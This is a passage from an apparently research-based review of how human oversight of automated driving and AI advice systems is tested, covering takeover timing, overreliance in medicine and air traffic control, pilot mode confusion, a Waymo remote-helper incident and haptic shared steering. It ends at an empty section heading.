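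### Choosing a time budget

The review by Liang and colleagues lists 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one the researchers tried. These experiments are good evidence that the shorter budgets were inadequate, but they don't show where the benefit of extra time ends.

A driver who is warned too early may see nothing wrong, mistake the request for a false alarm, and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, but they offer this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

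The best time budget also depends on what counts as a good takeover. The review identifies 38 measures of takeover quality and no agreed standard. A driver can achieve a long minimum time to collision, which some researchers regard as a sign of quality, by braking so hard that the car behind has trouble stopping. Response speed is an even less reliable measure. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. A test therefore has to record what the car did after the driver took over, including how close it came to other vehicles.

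A system can predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer, instead of using a fixed time budget. Liang and colleagues propose a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The resulting budgets were on average 13% closer to what their participants wanted than a fixed seven seconds was. But the researchers derived the rule from these same preferences, and nobody drove with it.

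The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 gets only 8.40. Prediction is also difficult, and the best model in the companion paper was off by 0.88 seconds on average, even though it used ratings that drivers gave after the takeover. A real car would have to make its prediction before the request, without those ratings.

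### Takeovers in ordinary driving

These experiments all measure takeover time from a request or a sudden hazard, but the driver of a Level 2 car can take over at any moment. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO (short for "advanced driver-assistance systems" and "takeover"), a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of such cars on real roads.

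Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance system disengaged. About a third of the clips show cars running openpilot, open-source software that uses machine learning, and the rest show cars running the manufacturer's own system. The main results do not separate learned systems from conventional automation.

Drivers often take over just to turn or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these takeovers and kept 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting required some judgement, and when team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

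In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, typically by only 0.08 seconds. This lead need not reflect foresight, because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. The finding matters mainly for measurement, because a tester who treats disengagement as the start of the driver's response will often record that start slightly late.

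In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. Suppose that a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is five seconds. If the car in front keeps its speed, the driver can avoid a crash by braking at slightly more than

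8² / (2 × 40) = 0.8 m/s²

but the time to collision starts to rise only when the braking exceeds

8² / 40 = 1.6 m/s²

If a driver brakes steadily at 1.2 m/s², the gap stops shrinking with 13 metres left, but the time to collision still falls while the driver is moving a foot to the brake and at the start of braking. Much of the 78.5% is therefore to be expected when people intervene during an approach. Wang and Zhou say that their data cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

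A smaller number of takeovers were clearly dangerous. Among 3,662 with a usable measurement, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 142, or 3.9%. The researchers also reviewed 749 cases selected for signs of danger, and 323 of these involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded signals. The system may have failed to track that vehicle properly, but the recordings are not enough to establish the cause.

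ADAS-TO cannot confirm or refute the estimate that one driver in 50 would exceed a seven-second budget, because many drivers in the dataset took over without a request, and Wang and Zhou do not count how many received one. These drivers were also supervising the system and should already have been watching the road, whereas a Level 3 driver may have been reading. The data show that the danger often continues after the driver has taken control, so a simulator test that ends when the driver first touches the brake would miss some of that danger.

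The drivers were not a random sample either. The researchers collected some of the recordings themselves around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers shared the rest as logs from openpilot-based equipment. People who record and share their driving are probably more interested in the technology than most car owners, and may know its limits better. The data also came disproportionately from a few drivers, with five accounting for 75 of the 308 disengagements in one analysis.

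## Overreliance and the rejection of sound advice

The drivers in ADAS-TO had all decided to take over, but a driver may also watch a hazard approach and do nothing, expecting the car to deal with it. Overreliance means following an AI system, or trusting it to act, when it is wrong. It covers complacency (checking the machine too little) and automation bias (letting its output replace one's own judgement). Underreliance means rejecting the AI system when it is right.

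Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do. A driver can trust the car and still brake, and a busy air traffic controller can accept advice they doubt. Testers therefore have to measure the two separately. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of advice from a large language model, participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and also rated how much they trusted it.

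Reliance also looks different depending on the AI system's role. When the system controls a machine, an operator who does nothing lets its decision stand, but when it only gives advice, usually nothing happens until the operator acts.

### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. One operator accepts every answer. Another checks them, fixes six of the ten errors, and overrides nine correct answers.

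| Operator | Errors caught | Sound answers overridden | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Checks the answers | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87 |

A company that looked only at the final score would prefer the first operator, who lets through ten errors instead of four. If a missed error does harm *m* and a wrong override does harm *r*, the second operator does less harm overall when

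4m + 9r < 10m, or m > 1.5r

In cancer screening, a missed tumour is surely more than 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan. That may not hold where wrongly overriding the system is also dangerous, as when a driver brakes hard on a motorway for no reason.

Testers need to know both how often operators reject the AI system's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones, because an operator who rejects everything catches every error but also discards every right answer.

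Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured both overreliance and the rejection of sound advice in a simulated hospital ward. Each of 38 intensive care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward had a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation on a screen and could then revise their doses. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

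The researchers wrote all the advice in this test themselves. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this includes cases where physicians only asked for a senior opinion and did not stop the recommendation. Its 29% figure for safe recommendations excludes such requests, although physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36% of them.

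Stopping a safe recommendation wasn't always a mistake. Nobody knows the best doses for a patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely, so they could reasonably prefer a different safe dose. Poor labelling probably explains little of the 29%, because doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

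The share of unsafe advice in the test also matters. A third of the recommendations in Festor and colleagues' test were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. If only one in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the test, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Physicians would probably soon start letting more recommendations through, and the test cannot show how many of those would be unsafe.

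Advice can also influence people who do not accept it outright. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved towards the recommended dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

The researchers measured how far each physician moved from an initial dose towards the recommended one. A physician who starts at 0.2 units, sees a recommendation of 0.6 and settles on 0.3 has moved a quarter of the way. This shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. However, the physicians who moved furthest towards unsafe doses tended to ask for a second opinion, which gives a hospital another chance to catch the error.

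### Following a system that is wrong

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence of overreliance on autonomous control from three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each supervised a car for half an hour as it steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. The test car braked by itself in the first experiment but did nothing in the other two, where 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

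Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the same 76 people and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel during the event, and about half never steered.

All 60 drivers in the third experiment had a half-hour lesson, mostly days before the drive, explaining that the car did not detect objects on the road. Sixteen of them still crashed. Most of those who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and some had expected the car to brake or steer. In the second experiment, which had 16 drivers, the car drifted out of its lane a quarter of an hour before it reached the bag. Six drivers let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced drivers more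 than the lesson or the earlier fault did, and months of use might strengthen the effect.

Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of them as having high trust, and all 21 who crashed were in this group. But the other 25 in the group avoided the obstacle, so a trust questionnaire would have been a poor predictor of who would crash. The ratings may also be biased, because a driver who has just hit something has a reason to say "I trusted the car".

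This Wizard-of-Oz test, with a safety driver in the back seat, may exaggerate the danger. Some participants remarked that it was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably do no harm. The test also had no group that drove by hand, so some drivers might have hit the obstacle even without automation. A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, did include manual driving. Drivers who supervised a Level 2 car responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than drivers in manual control.

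When an AI system only gives advice, the person still makes the decision, but this offers less protection than one might hope. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They received advice from an AI system that was supposedly 96% accurate. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign of a malfunction.

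The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the final ten recommendations were all wrong, so participants rejected the wrong advice 58% of the time and followed it 42% of the time. Random guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the advice had got worse, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the advice went from mostly right to always wrong. This seems to conflict with earlier research, which *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) summarises as showing that trust drops quickly once a system makes errors. Both findings can be true if people lose trust only over errors they recognise.

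The advice is a more likely cause than tiredness, although tiredness could have contributed because the blocks always came in the same order. Half the participants also classified each recording before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly. These participants' confidence in their first answers did fall, which suggests that they took disagreement with the machine as a sign of their own failings.

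Without such a baseline, testers can easily overestimate overreliance, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI system may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) deals with this by randomly assigning cases to consultations with or without the AI system's help.

### Rejecting a system that is right

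In the first ten cases, when the advice was still good, Schlicker and colleagues' participants had the opposite problem. They scored 81%, although they would have scored 90% by accepting everything. Let *a* be the share of right advice they followed and *c* the share of wrong advice they caught:

0.9a + 0.1c = 0.81

The value of *a* ranges from 0.90, if they caught none of the wrong advice, to 0.79, if they caught all of it, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the right recommendations.

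Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI system together should do better than the AI system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In their study, the pairs did no better than the AI system alone when the advice was good, and they did worse than the person alone in all three later blocks.

Air traffic controllers sometimes reject sound advice even when it matches their own earlier solution. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested how 16 professional controllers responded to advice on keeping aircraft apart. Westin (2017) describes the full procedure in *Strategic Conformance*. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About two weeks later they worked through the same scenarios, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the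 map and renaming the waypoints. This time a supposed automated aid suggested solutions, and the controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. All the suggestions were in fact human solutions, half of them the controller's own and half from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently.

The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions (25%) and 43% of their colleagues' equally workable ones. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page gives 61 rather than 64, which makes no practical difference.

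*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015), a follow-up study, found little support for the idea that controllers are prejudiced against machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so prejudice could explain at most one rejection. Some also said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

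Controllers' inconsistency is a better explanation. When 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times, they mostly kept the same general approach, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied details such as which way to turn it. A replayed solution may therefore have differed from what the controller would have chosen that day. Westin and colleagues also mention that some replays in the first experiment were averages of several solutions by the same controller.

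The rejections were not necessarily errors. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to find their own solutions. In real traffic, rejecting workable advice takes time and attention, and a controller who does it habitually gets little benefit from the aid.

More worryingly, the controllers accepted 75% of the suggestions in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. All the advice was workable, so accepting more of it did no harm here. But Westin suspects that the controllers evaluated it less thoroughly under time pressure. If so, they would also let faulty advice through when they had the least time to recover.

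Designers could raise acceptance by building an aid that solves problems the way the controller does. Westin points out that this could increase trust whether or not that trust is warranted. It would also undermine the reason for pairing a controller with an aid, because an aid that solves problems the same way is likely to miss the same things.

### Monitoring the driver's attention

Car makers try to prevent overreliance with cameras that check where drivers are looking and sensors that check whether they are holding the wheel. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, drivers got no reminders to look ahead, and within half an hour more than a third had looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second, the car gave these reminders, and no driver looked away for that long.

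The reminders clearly improved attention, but 28% of the drivers who got them still crashed. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no obvious difference. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm, but Pipkorn and colleagues also found that the drivers holding the wheel did not steer any earlier. They suggest that holding the wheel might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver can correct it by reflex.

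A camera can detect whether the driver is looking at an obstacle, but not whether the driver expects the car to brake for it. Behaviour earlier in the drive may give a clue. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) studied 54 of the same drivers and linked crashing to three habits: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. A car could monitor these habits and intervene long before an emergency. But the researchers identified them in drivers whose crashes they already knew about, and have yet to show that the habits predict crashes in new drivers.

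### Explanations and second opinions

Festor and colleagues' screen offered four kinds of explanation for the AI's advice, including a list of the patient data that had supposedly influenced the recommendation most. Physicians looked at the screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look any more than usual at the explanations, which in theory should help them spot bad reasoning. They did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often either.

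The eye tracker worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians. They may also have recognised an extreme overdose at a glance and needed no explanation. Subtler errors would have been a fairer test. The study did not compare physicians with and without explanations, so it provides no evidence that explanations made their decisions safer.

Westin and colleagues compared two displays with nine trainee controllers. The trainees found one much better for understanding why the aid had suggested a solution, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. What matters most for safety is whether the clearer display would have helped them reject bad advice, and the experiment could not test this because all the advice was workable.

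In the intensive care study, junior physicians asked for a senior opinion in 70% of cases, and senior physicians did so in 28%. Requests were more common after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%), but a hospital would still need senior staff to deal with many cases where the advice was safe. A colleague can also persuade a physician to accept unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per physician, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script to argue for the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had meant to stop the recommendation but changed their minds.

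### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half their participants classify each recording before they saw the advice, with the option to change their answer afterwards, while the others saw the advice first. The researchers expected the first group to catch more errors, but in the last block, when all the advice was wrong, the first group scored 52% and the second scored 65%.

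With 24 people in each group, this result isn't strong evidence that deciding first does harm. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap that runs from about two points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The large benefit the researchers had hoped for therefore seems unlikely, at least in this task. Participants had often given the right answer and then abandoned it. Schlicker and colleagues think the advertised accuracy of 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves rather than the machine.

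The intensive care study cannot settle the question, because all its physicians chose their doses before they saw the advice. Deciding first may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as maintaining diagnostic skills. It also gives testers a record of what people would have done alone. However, a driver who has three seconds to avoid a rubbish bag does not have time to decide before seeing the advice.

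Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions, since they can look for statistical changes across many patients. This is sensible, but the choice of statistic matters. In their experiment, the advice labelled six, seven, six and five recordings abnormal in successive blocks of ten. A hospital tracking only how often the system reported a problem would have seen almost nothing unusual, even in the block where every answer was wrong. To detect that failure, it would have to compare the advice with diagnoses that doctors had confirmed by other means.

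## Mode confusion and shared control

Nearly all the drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments were looking at the road just before they reached the obstacle, yet some of those who hit it had expected the car to brake or steer. Their expectation was an example of mode confusion, a false belief about what an AI system is doing or will do next. Mode confusion is one of the beliefs that can lead to overreliance, which is a behavior.

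A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds. Caps lock, for example, puts a keyboard in a different mode, and someone can type a password carefully and still get it wrong. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) describe mode errors as actions that suit one mode when the machine is in another. These errors are more likely if a machine has many modes and can switch between them by itself.

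Mode confusion can occur because an operator missed a change of mode, or because the operator saw the change but did not understand it. Testers have to find out which happened, because an alarm may be enough to correct inattention but may not help an operator who is already looking at the right display.

### The Boeing 747-400 study

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) examined this in a simulator of the Boeing 747-400, an airliner with conventional automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Twenty pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. All flew only the 747-400 in their jobs. An experimenter acted as the second pilot, and instructions from air traffic control came from another location. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and tested their knowledge of the automation after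 the flight.

The script included a runway change that deleted the takeoff speeds from the flight computer, and instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route. It also included a trap involving two similar modes. In VNAV PTH mode, the aircraft follows its programmed vertical path and starts to descend at the right point, while in VNAV ALT it stays at its current altitude. The researchers arranged for the aircraft to be in VNAV ALT while cruising.

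In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH before it was due to descend. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing. The remaining seven either never looked at the label or looked at it while the eye tracker was losing data. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman add that many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend and did not understand why.

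Three times during the flight, the researchers also displayed a false mode for several minutes that made no sense for that phase of flight. Eleven pilots looked at the first false mode, ten at the second and ten at the third, but a pilot reported the mode as wrong in only one of these 31 cases. Some pilots may have noticed the error and said nothing because the aircraft was still flying normally. Even so, one in 31 is a very poor result for people whose job includes checking that display.

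The researchers also measured how often pilots failed to look at the mode display within 20 seconds of a genuine change:

| Type of mode change | No look within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

Pilots select modes on a panel separate from the display, so in about a third of cases they pressed a button without checking the result. They were also slightly more likely to miss less expected changes, which are the ones they most need to see.

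A pilot can notice a change out of the corner of an eye, or already know that it is coming, so these percentages do not directly measure unawareness. But the false modes show that eye tracking can also make pilots seem more aware than they are.

Because the second pilot was an experimenter, the study did not show whether a normal crew would have caught the errors. Mumaw and colleagues also review a 2006 experiment in a Boeing 737 simulator, in which six real crews flew from Amsterdam to London twice. The crews were supposed to look at each mode change and then call it out. They made 146 callouts for 521 changes, and in 114 of the callouts the pilot spoke before looking at the display. Of the 418 changes with usable eye-tracking data, 40% were not looked at within 20 seconds. Adding a second pilot evidently doesn't ensure that errors are caught if both pilots have the same habits.

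Mumaw, who worked for Boeing in 2000, blamed much of the confusion on training that taught pilots how to operate the modes but not why they existed or when to use them. Boeing planned to improve training first because new cockpit designs would take longer. As a manufacturer, Boeing had an obvious interest in starting with training, but the pilots' surprise at VNAV ALT suggests they did need better explanations. Training also has to cover every function that can move the controls, but most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of one such function, MCAS.

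### How testers can detect a false belief

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, because an operator has to see a mode, notice what it is, understand what it implies and then act. A tester could pause the 747 flight during cruise, hide the displays and ask the pilot to name the current mode. A pilot who cannot name it has probably not noticed it. A pilot who says "VNAV ALT" but expects the aircraft to descend by itself has noticed the mode but misunderstood it. A pilot who correctly expects the aircraft to stay level may be planning to change the mode later.

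Asking a pilot about the mode during the flight reminds them to check it. Asking after the flight avoids the interruption but relies on the pilot's memory. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the operator's actions may be the best measure, provided the scenario requires an action that only someone who understood the mode would take. The VNAV ALT trap meets this condition well, because the aircraft stays level unless the pilot intervenes.

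### Mode confusion in cars

Cars now have separate functions for steering, keeping distance and emergency braking, and de Winter and colleagues point out that drivers may not know which ones are active. For example, a driver could cancel the cruise control and wrongly assume that the steering assistance is off too. Most drivers also get far less training than the 747 pilots had.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator looked at the speedometer less often when the car was driving itself, and shifted their gaze more while handing over or taking back control. Checking the speed less makes sense when the car is controlling it, but a driver who wrongly thought the car was controlling it might do the same. To detect mode confusion, researchers would have to compare what each driver believed with what the car was doing.

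*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) comes closer to doing this. Its participants rode in a moving simulator whose automated driving system failed silently, with no takeover request. Each person encountered six failures, three with a visible hazard and three with a hazard they had to infer from the surroundings. The researchers compared a baseline display with three versions of an interface designed to help drivers anticipate trouble. After each takeover, the simulator paused while the participant answered questions about the situation, their trust in the car and how safe they felt.

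The pause lets researchers question drivers while the event is fresh in their minds, which may help distinguish a driver who understood the problem from one who grabbed the wheel in alarm. But it also cuts off the dangerous seconds after the takeover. Because the scenarios lasted only about five minutes, participants would also soon have learned to expect failures.

### A wrong answer from a remote helper

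A remote helper can also give an AI system false information, which the system may then act on. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, encountered a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

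The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the helper replied, which may have made it seem that the signals were off, but this is speculation. The helper was wrong about the bus rather than the car's mode. Still, the case shows how a person can make an AI system's behaviour worse, since the car had already correctly stopped.

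Testing the car and the helper separately could easily miss this problem. The car stops and asks for help, so it passes. The helper answers nearly all the test questions correctly and passes too. What matters is how the car uses the answer. Suppose that the car's sensors indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that the helper is right 98% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) If the helper's errors are independent of the sensors' errors, the chance that the signals are active after the helper says "No" is

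(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

If the car acted on a "No" from a very reliable helper, it would therefore still have about a one in six chance of illegally passing a bus full of children. It could instead wait or ask a second helper. A test should include deliberately wrong answers to see how the car responds. It should also put real helpers at their usual screens, with the usual delays and a long run of easy questions before the hard one.

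Waymo told the US road safety regulator in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. A software update cannot correct a helper's mistake unless it changes how the car responds to the helper's answer.

### Sharing control and handing it over

The Waymo car and its helper took turns. The car stopped, the helper answered, and the car drove on. In shared control, both partners do a task together, whereas in traded control they do it at different times. A takeover is the most familiar example of traded control. A car can use both kinds of control at once. For example, the driver and the AI system may share the steering while the cruise control alone controls the speed until the driver takes over.

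De Winter and colleagues complain that researchers use "shared control" far too loosely. They exclude warnings, because the person still has to carry out the action alone, and the software that stabilises some military aircraft, because it does a job that no pilot could do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, use the term for abrupt handovers of control from the car to the driver. Their experiment with 41 people is useful for studying takeovers, but it doesn't show how people steer while the car is steering too.

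### Blending two commands

One way to share control is to let a computer combine the two commands. If *h* is the person's command, *m* the machine's, and *a* the person's share of control, the vehicle carries out

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

The person has full control when *a* is 1, and the machine has full control when it is 0.

Suppose that there is an obstacle straight ahead. The person steers 10 degrees to the left to avoid it, and the machine steers 10 degrees to the right. If left is positive and the two have equal shares,

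u = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Either of them would have missed it alone. If the car needs at least five degrees of steering in either direction to get past, it will hit the obstacle whenever *a* is between 0.25 and 0.75. An unequal split is safer here, regardless of which partner gets the larger share. The blended robot controller that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested failed in the same way.

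Blending can also cause mode confusion. For example, a driver may turn the wheel left while the car goes straight on, and feel nothing through the wheel that explains why. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) warn in *Haptic shared control* that people find it hard to know when or how to disagree with such a system because they cannot tell what it is contributing.

They prefer haptic shared control, in which a motor applies force to the same wheel that the driver is holding. The angle of the wheel still determines where the car goes, so the driver can feel what the machine wants and push back. In a simple model, each partner acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a preferred angle. If the driver's spring has stiffness *k*ₕ and the motor's has stiffness *k*ₘ, the wheel settles where the two forces balance:

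kₕ(h − u) = kₘ(u − m)

Solving this for *u* gives the blending formula again, with

a = kₕ / (kₕ + kₘ)

The designer chooses only the motor's stiffness. A driver who tenses both arms until they are three times as stiff as the motor has a share of 0.75, which is just enough to get past the obstacle in the example. Abbink and colleagues say that the driver always keeps final authority if the motor's force stays below what a person can overcome.

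That force causes a problem when it suddenly disappears. Suppose a driver is turning the wheel to the left with a torque, or twisting force, of 3 newton metres, while the motor applies 2 newton metres to the right. The net torque is 1 newton metre to the left. If the motor suddenly stops applying torque, the net torque triples to 3 newton metres, even though the driver has not changed anything, and it stays that high until the driver relaxes.

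### Why testers cannot score the partners separately

A tester can record the driver's torque and the motor's torque separately, but these recordings do not show how well the driver would have steered alone. The driver pushes harder when the motor pushes the wrong way and may hardly push at all when the motor steers well. It would be misleading to record someone's steering with one motor setting and replay it with another, because a real driver would have responded to the new force.

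Blame is just as hard to assign. In the obstacle example, both partners chose a safe path, so the fault lies in the rule for combining their commands. If a driver steers against the motor and then swerves when it cuts out, an investigator could blame the driver for pushing too hard, the motor for cutting out or the designer for making the motor so strong.

Changing *a* also changes what the driver does, so the results for one setting do not apply to another. If 20 out of 20 drivers can control a fault with a weak motor, that is no evidence that they could control the same fault with a strong one. Even an update that makes the steering assistance slightly firmer calls for a new test with people.

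### Experiments with haptic steering

In normal driving, haptic support usually helps. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2005 simulator experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which the support improved lane keeping by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. But when the researchers put objects in the middle of the lane, drivers with the support worked harder and hit more objects than drivers without it. The motor kept pulling the supported drivers back to the path that led into the object.

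Abbink and colleagues' laboratory at TU Delft tried to solve this by letting the driver choose which way to go. When an obstacle appeared, the system made the wheel less stiff around the angle that led straight into it. In very urgent cases, the wheel pushed away from that angle, so it would have taken effort to keep heading for the obstacle. Once the driver had chosen a side, the motor helped to steer that way. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than drivers steering manually, and they responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. This resolves the disagreement over whether to steer left or right, as long as the system detects the obstacle.

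A system can also vary its force continuously, such as by pushing harder as the car nears the edge of its lane. Another approach treats the machine like a horse, which does most of the steering when the rider holds the reins loosely and gives way when the rider tightens them. This second system has two distinct settings, and a firm, sustained push from the pilot or driver can switch between them. Someone who changes the setting without realising it could experience mode confusion again.

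### When the support fails

A simulator experiment at TU Delft, published in 2015, tested what happens when haptic steering support cuts out. The support, a conventional automated system, calculated where the car would be one second later and pushed the wheel accordingly. Thirty-two people drove along an empty, winding road at a fixed speed of 100 km/h, once without support and once with each of four versions of it. Two versions guided the driver continuously, one twice as strongly as the other. The remaining two acted only if the car was heading more than half a metre from the centre of the lane, and one of these then kept pushing until the car was nearly back in the middle.

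Towards the end of each drive, the support switched off without warning just before a bend. The researchers compared this bend with an identical one earlier in the drive. The table gives the average of the drivers' largest distances from the centre of the lane.

| Steering support | Support working | Support cut out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond half a metre only | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
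| Beyond half a metre, then back to the middle | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The support that helped drivers most while it worked also left them worst off when it failed. The pattern is consistent, although only the double-strength version was significantly worse after the failure than driving without support. Drivers who had been resisting the continuous guidance just before it cut out tended to stray further towards the inside of the bend, as expected from the torque example.

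The strong guidance also shows why testers can learn little about a driver from good lane keeping alone. If the driver let go of the wheel completely, the car would average 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than the 0.23 metres averaged by people steering without any support.

The researchers argued that the failures were less dangerous than driving without continuous support. After the strong guidance cut out, the shortest time in which the car would have crossed the edge of its lane averaged 3.7 seconds. Without support, it was 2.4 seconds during the earlier part of the drive. But the first figure covers about 14 seconds of driving and the second covers more than six minutes, which gave drivers many more chances to get close to the edge. People who had driven without support had a minimum of 5.2 seconds in the same bend, so the failure did reduce the margin of safety for drivers who had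 been using the guidance.

Participants usually noticed when the continuous guidance switched off. Most of those using the occasional guidance did not notice, and could not have, because it would rarely have pushed the wheel even when on. They could have driven for miles wrongly believing that it would correct them if they drifted. Designers therefore have to choose between continuous guidance, which lets drivers know it is working but encourages them to depend on it, and occasional guidance, which keeps them steering but can fail without their knowledge. Participants also found the continuous guidance more satisfying than the simpler of the two occasional versions.

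These results probably underestimate the effect of a real failure. The researchers had told participants that the support might shut down, and it did so in every drive that included it. They also tested only a complete loss of force. A motor that steers towards the wrong lane might be harder to deal with, since the driver would have to recognise the error and overpower the motor.

### The case for shared control

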